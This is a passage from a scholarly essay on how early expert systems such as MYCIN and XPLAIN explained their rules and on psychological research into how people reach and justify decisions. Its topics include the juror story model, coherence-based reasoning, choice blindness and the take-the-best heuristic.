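None of these steps appears in MYCIN. The rule contains only an age and a prohibition, so a student who asks why the drug is unsuitable can learn nothing more than that. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that he had puzzled over this rule since 1975 because he understood every word of it but couldn't see why it was correct. He gives the age limit there as 7, but in the 1983 analysis it is 8. The rule wouldn't help a reader decide between the two figures, but someone who knew the reason for it could look up when children's permanent teeth finish forming.

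Knowing the reason also lets a doctor break the rule sensibly. If a young child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work, discolored teeth are the lesser harm. The rule is the same for this child and for one with a mild infection. Clancey also describes a fungal meningitis that patients normally caught in the San Joaquin Valley. It appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the valley, because freak winds had carried the organism to them. A doctor who knew how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, while MYCIN had only its usual associations.

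Clancey found that experts often did not have these reasons in mind. When he asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. He concluded that experts mostly go straight from the facts to the conclusion, because the steps in between are the same from one patient to the next. He considered the link between a fact and a conclusion in a MYCIN rule psychologically valid. If he was right, a rule can match the way an expert decides and still contain no justification, because the expert doesn't use one either. However, his evidence came from working with the doctors who wrote the rules, and he ran no experiment on how they made diagnoses.

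The numbers in the rules needed explaining too. One rule assigns a certainty of .4 to the conclusion that *E. coli* is causing a patient's bacterial meningitis if the patient takes steroids. The rule omits the reason, which is that steroids weaken the body's defenses against bacteria that normally live in it. Clancey adds that the certainty factors in such rules usually mix two judgments, how likely the organism is and how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A reader cannot tell whether .4 means that *E. coli* is fairly common in these patients or less common but dangerous to miss.

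### What the order of the conditions hid

The conditions of an if-then rule all have to hold, so their order makes no difference to whether the rule applies. In MYCIN the order still mattered, because the program checked the conditions from first to last and set out to settle each one in turn. Clancey illustrates this with the "alcoholic rule", which has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
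2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The rule then concludes that the cause may be the pneumonia bacterium *Diplococcus* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2).

The opening conditions contain a plan for diagnosis. They ensure that the program establishes that the patient has meningitis before it determines the type, and that the meningitis is bacterial before it tests for particular bacteria. Clancey traced how the rules call on one another and showed that the whole system narrows the diagnosis in this way, from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to the organism. Teachers of medicine explain such a plan to students. MYCIN followed the plan but could not display it, because it existed only in the order of the conditions.

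The age condition has a different purpose, which is to stop MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks. A student who reads the rule could easily conclude that alcohol makes adults but not teenagers vulnerable to these bacteria, when its writers meant only that few teenagers are alcoholics.

Other features of the order in which MYCIN asked its questions were arbitrary. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had been entered first. A doctor using the program could not tell which parts of the sequence were deliberate and which were accidental. Similarly, a question may be at the top of a decision tree only because that tree happened to be chosen from several equivalent ones.

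Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which puts the strategy in separate, general rules, such as pursuing unusual causes when there are any. This took many hours with the original rule authors, who had to work out why they had included their conditions. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. Each rule was short and in plain English, so the difficulty came from what the rule authors had not written down.

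Clancey decided against putting every causal step into the rules that make the diagnosis. Doctors often cannot observe these steps, such as the route by which bacteria reached the brain, and have to infer them from the diagnosis. They use the causal story afterward to check that everything fits. Clancey wrote a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in terms of how an infection develops. For the alcoholic rule, it explained that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries bacteria into the lungs, and that their defenses are weak. A student could remember this and apply it elsewhere. The explanation showed why the rule was reasonable, but MYCIN had never used it to reach a diagnosis.

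### XPLAIN and the record of how a program was written

William Swartout studied the same problem using a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. He observed in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that translating a program's code into English can show a user what the program does but not why that is reasonable. Programmers need those reasons to write the program, but the finished code runs without them. Programmers could attach a written explanation to each part, but nothing would keep the explanations correct when someone changed the code.

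Swartout's solution, which he describes in full in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have a computer write the advisory program and record how it did so. The XPLAIN system started with two kinds of knowledge, medical facts and general principles for treatment. The facts included that too much digitalis makes the heart more likely to produce beats of its own, which can lead to a fatal rhythm, and that a high level of calcium in the blood has the same effect. One of the principles was that if a finding adds to a danger that the drug also creates, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose when it is present.

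XPLAIN applied the principle to the fact about calcium and produced code that checked the patient's calcium level and lowered the dose if the level was high. When a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN traced the record back to the effect that calcium and digitalis have in common. The same principle, applied to low potassium, produced another check with its own justification.

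This justification is faithful in a different sense from MYCIN's display. While advising on a patient, the program only compares a calcium level with a limit and adjusts a dose, without using heart rhythms. The explanation is correct about where that step came from. With a similar record, MYCIN could have shown a student that the concern was damage to children's teeth. It could have shown a doctor when a severe infection outweighs that damage only if someone had included that judgment among the principles.

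In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) extended the approach, arguing that knowing why a system was designed as it was would also make it easier to maintain. But someone had to state the reasons before the program existed, so the method could not help with rules that a computer finds in data, some of which experts would later reject.

### Reconstructive explanation

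Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, rejected the idea that an explanation should follow the program's own steps. They argued that a trace of those steps suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. A good explanation for a user may need to reorganize the reasoning and add facts that the program never used. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved by a second program. This program takes the expert system's conclusion and the evidence for it, then uses its own knowledge of the subject to build an argument connecting the two.

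People also reconstruct their reasoning when they explain it. A doctor who reaches a diagnosis after several false starts will usually give a colleague a clear case for it and leave out the false starts. Clancey's physicians also had to construct reasons for rules they already followed. A reconstructed explanation may therefore resemble human justification more closely than a trace does, while giving the user less information about the program.

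Such a reconstruction can hide an error in the rules. Suppose that a typing error changes the age limit in the tetracycline rule from 8 to 18, and the system rejects the drug for a pregnant 15-year-old. Doctors also avoid tetracycline in pregnancy, so the second program could cite the pregnancy and give the doctor a sound reason for a correct decision. The error would go unnoticed until the system refused the drug to another 15-year-old who could safely have taken it. A trace would have shown the wrong age limit at once. If the 15-year-old were not pregnant, the second program might find no medical argument for the refusal, and that failure would be a warning that something was wrong, provided the designers let the program report it.

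### Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors

Most of this work assumed that users would want justifications. The MYCIN group's survey of 200 physicians supported this assumption, finding that good explanations were the most important requirement for a system that gives clinical advice. But the survey showed only what physicians believed they wanted. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested how explanations affected people's belief in a system's conclusions.

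In a laboratory session, Ye and Johnson asked twenty practicing auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. They gave the auditors three types of explanation, based on a theory of the parts of an argument. The tetracycline rule, which the experiment did not use, can illustrate how the types differ.

| Type | What it gives the user | For the tetracycline rule |
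|---|---|---|
| Trace | The steps from the facts to the conclusion | The patient is 6, and the rule excludes patients under 8 |
| Justification | The reason why a step is sound | The drug would permanently discolor the child's teeth |
| Strategy | The overall plan for solving the problem | The program finds drugs that work on the organism, then removes those unsafe for the patient |

Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their beliefs the most. This fits Clancey's analysis, because a qualified auditor can often guess which facts led to a conclusion and is more likely to doubt whether those facts support it.

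The result is about persuasion, however, and a convincing justification could equally lead an auditor to accept a mistake. Because the system was a simulation, the experiment could not show whether a justification helps people understand how a working program reaches its answers. The ranking of the three types is only suggestive, because there were just twenty participants, all from one profession. Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006), later found that explanations made people more likely to follow a system's recommendations, and that novices and experts chose different kinds. Justifications may therefore not have the same advantage with beginners as with experienced auditors.

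### What the period left untested

By 1995 these researchers had established that a program can give good advice and report its rules accurately without containing the reasons that make the rules sound. Confirming this doesn't take a large experiment, because anyone can read the tetracycline rule and see that it doesn't mention teeth. Whether experts reach their decisions by such rules was much less certain. MYCIN's evaluations had compared its advice with that of doctors, but agreement between the two could not show how the doctors had reached their decisions.

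No one had shown that a justification helps people notice when a rule is wrong for the case in front of them. MYCIN was poorly suited to testing this because it treated each question separately and could not follow a conversation. The MYCIN group found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. In 1993 Clancey regretted that his analysis had not treated explanation as a negotiation between the two sides, an idea that later researchers built into dialogue systems.

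He also said that if he had seen this in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students, shown them cases it handled well, and challenged them to find clinic patients on whom it failed and to explain why.

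## Studies of how people revise and defend conclusions, 1977 to 2011

A student who found a patient on whom MYCIN failed would have had to change either the diagnosis or one of the rules behind it. People face the same choice whenever a conclusion clashes with something they believe. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) describe an early study by Esch, who told participants about Bob, a man who thinks Jim is stupid and a bore. Bob admires some poems, then learns that Jim wrote them. When Esch asked how Bob would react, 46% of participants expected him to think better of Jim and 29% expected him to think worse of the poems. Most of the others resolved the conflict another way, such as by doubting that Jim had written the poems.

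A linear score or a rule list computes a decision from the facts of a case, and the decision never alters those facts. Research on jurors, lawsuits and everyday inference suggests that people often reason in the other direction too, judging the facts differently as they lean towards a decision. Other research suggests that people's accounts of how they reached a decision are unreliable.

### Jurors who build a story

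Jurors hear evidence out of order and with gaps, from witnesses who contradict each other. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors make sense of it by building a story in which motives and goals connect one event to the next. According to this story model, jurors learn the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions and choose the one that best fits their story. For example, a juror who believes the defendant was pinned against a wall must decide whether this meets a legal requirement that he was unable to escape.

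Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe three things that affect a juror's confidence in a story:

- Coverage is the extent to which the story accounts for the evidence.
- Coherence depends on whether the story is free of contradictions, fits what the juror knows about the world, and has all its parts, including motives.
- Uniqueness means that no other coherent story explains the same evidence.

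The meaning of a piece of evidence can depend on which story a juror accepts. At the former football player O. J. Simpson's trial for two murders, the evidence included a pair of socks from his bedroom with a victim's blood on them. In the prosecution's story, Simpson left the socks there after the killings, while in one of the defense's stories, the police planted the blood to frame him. A juror can hardly give the blood a fixed weight before choosing between these stories, because it supports guilt in one and police misconduct in the other.

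To test the model, Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, asked people from jury pools to decide a murder case and interviewed them. Those who reached different verdicts had built different stories but understood the possible verdicts in much the same way. However, the interviews might have prompted people to tell stories. In a second study, participants who had already decided a case tried to recognize sentences from the evidence. They were more likely to recognize sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, and also more likely to think they recognized such sentences when they had never heard them. Nobody had asked these participants for a story, but they could still have chosen a verdict first and then built a story to justify it to themselves.

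Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested whether stories cause verdicts by varying how easy each side's story was to build. They played 130 students a recorded summary of the murder case, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defense. Each side's statements came either in the order the events had happened or in the order witnesses had given them at the trial. The table shows how many students chose a guilty verdict.

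| | Defense in order of events | Defense in order of witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in order of events | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in order of witnesses | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same 100 statements, so a score with a fixed weight for each statement would be the same in every group and could not explain why guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78%. This is good evidence that the way evidence is organized affects verdicts, but slightly weaker evidence for stories in particular, because a sensible order makes any kind of argument easier to follow. One result also does not fit well with the principle of uniqueness. Students who heard both sides in the order of events had two well-told stories to choose from, yet they were more confident than the other students, which Pennington and Hastie had not predicted.

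Whether people add up evidence may also depend on when someone asks for their opinion. In later experiments on the story model, participants who gave one judgment at the end of a case behaved as the model predicts. When participants gave a new judgment after each block of evidence, a running total described their judgments better. Clinicians may therefore reason more like a linear score when they fill in a form one sign at a time than when they hear the whole history first.

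In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington accept that formulas that weight and add the evidence seem to describe some decisions accurately, but say that these formulas give no detailed picture of how people understand the evidence or decide whom to believe. They also found that a juror's story can change what the juror takes the law to mean. The instructions on self-defense in one case required the defendant to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors were supposed to apply this to the facts as a fixed rule, but they worked out what it meant by imagining what he could have done before the fatal fight. They often concluded that he should never have been there, and so had lost his right to claim self-defense. Hastie and Pennington point out that this misreads the instruction.

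### Ratings that shift toward the verdict

The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon directly measured whether people change their minds about single pieces of evidence, which Pennington and Hastie's experiment on the order of evidence had not done. In their 1999 paper, *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, students first rated a series of separate claims from −5 to 5, such as that the Internet resembles a newspaper and that it resembles a telephone system. A few minutes later, the students acted as judges in a lawsuit in which the same claims appeared as arguments.

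In the lawsuit, a software company called Quest was suing Jack Smith, an investor who had posted a negative message about it on an electronic bulletin board. Its share price had then collapsed and the company had gone bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points:

- whether the message was well founded
- whether it had caused the collapse
- whether Smith had acted out of spite
- whether he had broken a company regulation
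- whether society should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not

Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Although the case was evenly balanced, 75% chose one of the two highest confidence levels for their verdict. Holyoak and Simon combined the ratings so that positive numbers favored Quest.

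| | Average rating before the case | Average rating after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Students who decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Students who decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

Students' views of the arguments also came to depend on each other. The six points and the verdict form 21 pairs, of which only two had a significant positive correlation before the case and 20 did afterward. At first, students who liked the newspaper analogy tended, if anything, to like the telephone analogy too (a correlation of .28), but by the end those who accepted one usually rejected the other (−.65).

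The students might have been rationalizing a verdict they had already reached. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding. While waiting, they stated which way they were leaning and rated the arguments again. They then learned that no ruling would come, gave their own verdict and rated the arguments a final time. Nearly all the change in ratings had occurred by the second rating. Holyoak and Simon concluded that people's assessments of the arguments shift while they are deciding and help to produce the verdict. But 24 of the 30 kept to the leaning they had just stated, so some had probably already decided in private, though at least some had not, since the other six switched sides. In later experiments with a legal case, described in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, people who changed their preferred verdict changed their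 view of the facts to match.

In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon told some of 64 students that Smith had a record of constructive criticism, and the rest that he had a record of harming and libeling companies. Only 28% of the first group decided in favor of Quest, compared with 78% of the second. The second group also became more likely to accept that Smith's message was unfounded and that it had caused the collapse.

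Some of this is reasonable, because a history of libel is evidence that a new accusation is also false, but it is not evidence that the Internet resembles a newspaper. The two groups did not differ significantly on that question or on whether to regulate speech. Holyoak and Simon also compared several statistical models of the results. In the best one, Smith's past affected the students' view of his motive, which affected their verdict, which in turn affected their view of the other arguments. This model fitted better than those in which his past made him less credible in general. The evidence that the verdict influenced the students' view of the arguments comes more from this comparison and the first experiment than from the direct effect of Smith's past.

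The students also misremembered their original ratings. When asked to repeat them, those who had decided for Smith gave an average of −0.81 on the points other than his motive, but their actual average had been −0.34. People who don't remember holding a different view cannot explain to others why they changed it.

### A network in which influence runs both ways

Holyoak and Simon explain these shifts by constraint satisfaction. In a model of this kind, each belief and each possible verdict is a node with a number that represents how strongly the person accepts it. A positive link joins two nodes that support each other, and a negative link joins two that conflict. Each node repeatedly pushes the nodes it is linked to up or down, until the numbers stop changing. Simon and Read give a formula for how well the numbers fit together:

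coherence = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the values of two nodes and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between them. The double sum is halved because it counts every pair twice. Two beliefs that the person accepts raise the total if their link is positive and lower it if it is negative.

A small invented network shows the process. A judge in the Quest case considers only two arguments, both of which would favor Smith. On a scale from −1 to 1, she gives 0.6 to the claim that his message was well founded. She slightly doubts that the Internet is like a telephone system, and gives that −0.1. If m and t are her current ratings of the two claims and v is her leaning toward Smith, then

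v = 0.5m + 0.5t

m = 0.6 + 0.5v

t = −0.1 + 0.5v

The first equation is a linear score. The other two feed the verdict back into the arguments.

| | Message well founded (m) | Internet like a telephone (t) | Leaning toward Smith (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.600 | −0.100 | 0.250 |
| After one round | 0.725 | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| After two rounds | 0.788 | 0.088 | 0.438 |
| When the values settle | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.500 |

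A linear score stops at the first row. It gives a decision for Smith, with the telephone analogy counting slightly against him. The network gives the same decision, but by the end the judge accepts the analogy and could cite it as one of her reasons, although she has learned nothing new about telephones or the Internet. Over the same rounds, the network's coherence rises from about 0.06 to 0.25.

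The final verdict, 0.5, also equals the sum of the two original ratings, 0.6 and −0.1. Solving the three equations shows that this holds whatever ratings the judge starts with. A researcher who recorded only the first ratings and the final verdicts would therefore find that a linear formula fits them perfectly, but would miss the changes in between. Hoffman warned of this when he called such formulas paramorphic.

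Holyoak and Simon ran a larger model, in which the two rival verdicts inhibit each other with a weight of −0.20. Each argument has a link of 0.10 to the verdict it supports and a link of −0.10 to the argument that directly opposes it. The simulated judge began close to neutral on everything, but disagreed a little more with regulating the Internet than with anything else. After 50 rounds of updating, the verdict for Smith stood at 0.92 out of a possible 1, and the judge accepted all of Smith's arguments and rejected all of Quest's. Similarly, in the first experiment, the students' view on regulating the Internet was the only early answer that predicted their verdict.

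The simulation shows only that such a mechanism could have produced the students' behavior. Holyoak and Simon chose the links themselves and did not model how a person would form them. Simon and Read later compared a similar network with people's judgments about a student suspected of cheating. The network's values correlated with the average ratings at .68.

Influence in both directions is often useful. In an example from Simon and Read, a reader faces three smudged letters, each of which could be either of two letters. Only "BED" makes a word, so the reader settles on it and then reads each letter to fit it. Someone who had to identify every letter before considering the word would be stuck.

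### Withdrawing a conclusion when a condition is added

People may also withdraw a conclusion because of new information, even though nothing they relied on was false. Everyday reasoning is often defeasible in this sense, whereas in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, the psychologist Ruth Byrne (1989) used simple arguments to study how people revise conclusions. In one, the premises were that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. According to *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, virtually all participants agreed that she will study late in the library. Byrne then added a third premise, that she will study late there if the library stays open. Only 38% then accepted the conclusion, although it still followed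 logically from the first two premises.

People are less likely to draw a valid inference when they learn of a further condition that the conclusion depends on, which psychologists call the suppression effect. Byrne and colleagues (1999), in *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences*, found it again using the rule that a woman goes to a play if she meets her friend. Participants were less likely to infer from the meeting that she went to the play once they read that she also needs enough money. Neth and Beller (1999), in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, note that other added premises stop people from making invalid inferences. For example, people told that a woman is in the library if she has an essay to write may wrongly infer from her being there that she has an essay, but not if they are also told that she might go there to read a textbook.

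The effect was a problem for the theory that people reason by formal rules of logic, because such a rule should apply whenever the premises have the right form. Byrne favored a rival theory, in which people imagine the possible situations and look for one that contradicts the conclusion. In *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, Chan and Chua (1994) argued that neither theory was adequate and that the relative salience of the conditions matters.

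Another possibility is that Byrne's participants revised a premise and then reasoned correctly from it. The mention of opening hours may have led them to reread the first statement as "if she has an essay to write and the library is open", from which the conclusion does not follow unless the library is known to be open. Neth and Beller found that participants could put their background knowledge about such conditions into formally correct words, which fits this account. Other experimenters found that the effect disappeared when participants could also choose answers about the added condition, so the limited answers in the original task may have caused part of it.

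Many researchers have since stopped treating classical logic as the standard. Oaksford (2020) describes a shift over about 25 years toward judging everyday reasoning by probability. Suppose the woman has had an essay to write on 100 days, and the library was closed on 5 of them. She went there on 90 of the other 95. Knowing only that she has an essay to write, we can be 90% confident that she will go. If we then learn that the library is closed, our confidence should fall to zero, even though our beliefs about her habits haven't changed.

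Interpretable models can handle exceptions of this kind if someone has included them. A rule list could begin with "if the library is closed, she will not go", which would take effect before the rule about essays. A linear score can subtract points for an exception, and the one Pafla and colleagues describe does this for a clear cause outside the heart. But these models cannot respond to an exception nobody listed, whereas Byrne's participants saw that the library's opening hours mattered once they were mentioned.

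### Reflective equilibrium

Simon and Read treat reasoning as good only if it goes from premises to conclusions and never back. By that standard, the students in the Quest case reasoned badly. Some philosophers, however, hold that revising a premise because of its consequences is a normal part of justification.

Nelson Goodman proposed this view in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to explain what justifies a rule of inference. He thought we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, and change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept. Goodman admitted that this is circular, but he thought the agreement we reach between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs.

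John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it "reflective equilibrium". We are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, so we would change any principle that allowed them. We are less sure how society should distribute wealth, and there we may let our principles correct our first impressions. Rawls gave weight only to judgments that people make calmly and without a personal stake in the answer. People reach equilibrium when their principles and judgments agree, though a new case can always upset it.

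A doctor in the clinic with the points system might accept the principle of referring anyone with at least two signs, and then see a 70-year-old whose chest hurts because he fell off a ladder. Referring him seems pointless. She can change the principle to exclude pain with an obvious cause, or she can decide that her first impression was wrong and that she should refer him anyway because of his age. In both cases, a colleague can examine her reason for the change.

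Reflective equilibrium is a theory of what makes a conclusion justified, not a finding about behavior, and the experiments on coherence do not show that people reach it. The students in the Quest case misremembered their original opinions, so they apparently did not know what they had changed and why, as the doctor does. Their arguments may have become consistent without any student deciding to make them so.

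Agreement among a person's beliefs may also not be enough to justify them. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) that many people would, even on reflection, accept both the gambler's fallacy and the inferences that go with it. Someone who believes that red becomes more likely after a long run of black, and bets accordingly, has principles and judgments that agree, but the belief is still mistaken. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that fuller reflection would include probability theory. That makes equilibrium harder to reach, and much harder to recognize from a person's sense that their beliefs fit together.

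### Whether people know their own reasons

If people do not notice their opinions shifting, their explanations may leave out what caused the shift. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

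Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which people read about a woman applying for a job and then judged her. The researchers varied facts about her between readers, such as whether she had good grades or had spilled coffee during the interview, so they could measure how much each fact changed the average judgment. For most of the judgments, what readers said had influenced them bore little relation to these measured effects. Their explanations closely matched the guesses of other people, who had not read about the woman and were asked how such facts would affect someone. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior as an outsider would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. Readers accurately described the influences only on their judgments of her intelligence. Most people share a theory of which facts indicate intelligence,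 and here the theory was correct.

The shoppers probably could not have answered correctly, because the effect of position shows up only in a comparison of many shoppers, and each of them made one choice. A shopper may have looked at the stockings from left to right and found that the last pair felt slightly better. In that case, "it felt better" is an accurate report of her experience but doesn't explain why the pair felt better.

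K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of people's reports depends on how researchers obtain them. People can report what they are currently paying attention to, so their reports are fairly reliable when they think aloud during a task or describe it immediately afterward. They cannot report what they never attended to. If someone asks them later why they did something, they may have to infer an answer, and its accuracy will depend on how well they understand themselves. Ericsson and Simon also warned that asking people to explain each step as they go can change how they carry out the task.

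By these standards, Kleinmuntz's tape recordings of clinicians thinking aloud are better evidence of reasoning than the weights that Hoffman's judges stated afterward. But if people's opinions of the arguments shift toward a verdict without their noticing, as Simon and Read believe mostly happens, a recording would contain the revised opinions but not the process that revised them. People who have to justify their decisions, such as loan officers and doctors, also rarely think aloud while deciding. They usually explain a decision later, when asked why, which is the condition that Ericsson and Simon trusted least.

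### Choice blindness

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people for reasons that could not have caused their choices. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which one they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

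Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. The researchers put detection at no more than 26%, even counting those who said later that they had suspected something. The rest explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. The researchers found no significant difference in how emotional, specific or certain these explanations were compared with those for real choices.

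The man's remark about earrings cannot describe why he chose the first photograph. This doesn't mean that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false. Someone who picks a face because of its smile and then mentions the smile is right, even if she could have explained the opposite choice just as fluently. But the experiment shows that fluency and detail are little evidence that an explanation is true, at least for quick choices with nothing at stake. Levy and colleagues found people similarly poor at telling which steps in an AI model's written reasoning had influenced later ones.

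### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber interpreted such findings differently. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they proposed that reasoning, by which they meant producing and assessing explicit reasons, evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge the arguments they hear. They thought most everyday conclusions come from quicker, intuitive processes, and that people look for reasons afterward, when they expect to have to defend themselves.

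This would explain why people look for evidence that supports their own side. This habit is a serious fault in someone trying to find the truth alone, but it is useful to an advocate. It need not harm a group either, because the members can divide the work of considering the different sides if each makes the best case for one view and the others examine it critically.

Their main evidence came from problems that people solve much better together. In the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of people working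 alone solved the task, compared with 75% of small groups. Moshman and Geil attributed the difference more to the reasoning in the discussions than to members copying someone who already knew the answer.

Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, later used choice blindness to test the theory. Participants solved logical problems and gave arguments for their answers. They were then shown one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument. People evidently apply a higher standard to other people's reasons than to their own, as the theory predicts.

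Critics accepted much of this evidence but disputed what it shows about the purpose of reasoning. Jonathan Evans titled his reply *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing* (2011). People also reason when they have nobody to persuade, such as when they plan a journey or work out why a machine has stopped. An ability can work well in discussion without having evolved for it. The selection task also has an answer that any group member can demonstrate to the rest. Groups whose members already agree on a political question often become more extreme after discussing it, which Mercier and Sperber acknowledged and explained by the lack of anyone to argue the other side.

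The experiments suggest that people judge other people's reasons better than their own, even if the theory is wrong about evolution. Computer scientists who later built explanations as arguments and dialogues could draw on this finding, because their systems let a user challenge a reason. A reader can criticize a printed list of weights but has nobody to argue with.

### Matching the process or matching the reasons

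A model that matches how people reach a decision can therefore conflict with one that matches the reasons they give for it. In the experiment that varied Smith's past, 48 of the 64 students (75%) gave the verdict predicted by a single rule, which is that Quest wins if Smith has a record of libel and Smith wins otherwise. The experimenters assigned that record at random, so we know it affected the verdicts. But many students who decided for Quest had also come to believe several of its other arguments, and would have thought that the rule left out most of their reasons. A linear score that added up those arguments would look much more like their justification, but it would treat several opinions that had shifted along with the verdict as independent inputs.

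The conflict is sharper in the stockings study. A model that gives pairs points for being on the right predicts what shoppers choose, but no shopper would accept position as a reason for preferring a pair. A model that scores the softness of the fabric would use reasons shoppers recognize, but it could not predict their choices because all four pairs were the same. An honest account of how a decision was reached can even weaken its justification. If a judge admitted that she came to believe the telephone analogy partly because she already leaned toward Smith, Quest would have grounds for an appeal.

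The way people reach a decision sometimes matches the way they justify it. A nurse who refers patients because they have at least two signs can report her procedure accurately and cite the same rule if a colleague asks why she referred someone. Explicit procedures of this kind are common in medicine and administration. Reasoning and justification differ mostly in decisions like the one about Quest, where the evidence is ambiguous and nobody has written down how to combine it. In such cases, what a model learns depends on whether it is trained on judges' verdicts, which reflect what influenced them, or on their written opinions, which reflect what they were willing to defend.

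## Short decision rules as theories of human choice, 1996 to 2026

In the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed rules much simpler than a weighted sum. They meant these rules to describe the steps people take, unlike Hoffman, who called his formulas paramorphic. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) objected that regression assumes a mind with unlimited time, knowledge and computing power. They preferred rules that look up one fact at a time and stop at the first one that settles the question. If people follow such rules, an interpretable model could match both their decisions and how they reach them.

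### Take-the-best

Their main rule, take-the-best, is for questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It uses cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population, and assumes that the person has a rough idea of which cues are most reliable.

1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognize neither, guess.
2. If you recognize both, recall the most reliable cue for each.
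3. If one city has the feature and you don't know the other to have it, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise, move on to the next most reliable cue.
5. If you run out of cues, guess.

The reliability of a cue is its validity,

v = R / (R + W)

where R and W are the numbers of pairs in which the cue points to the right and the wrong city. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, a team in the top soccer league has a validity of .87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1 but separates only 2% of pairs, so it seldom helps.

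The two pairs of cities below are invented, but the validities come from Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B | City C | City D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once held an exposition | .91 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Top-league soccer team | .87 | no | no | no | yes |
| On the intercity rail line | .78 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Has a university | .71 | no | yes | yes | yes |
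| Weighted sum | | 1.69 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 2.36 |

Take-the-best uses only the expositions, so it chooses A over B and C over D. The weighted sum also chooses A over B, but it chooses D over C because D's three other features outweigh C's exposition. Take-the-best is noncompensatory, meaning no combination of weaker cues can overrule a stronger one.

Whether take-the-best and a sum of points choose the same option can depend on how the sum treats the answer "no". In an example from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, take-the-best chooses the first of two cities. The second city scores higher, 2.3 to 1.7, if the sum counts only the features each city has, but the first scores higher, 1.0 to 0.8, if the sum also subtracts points for missing features.

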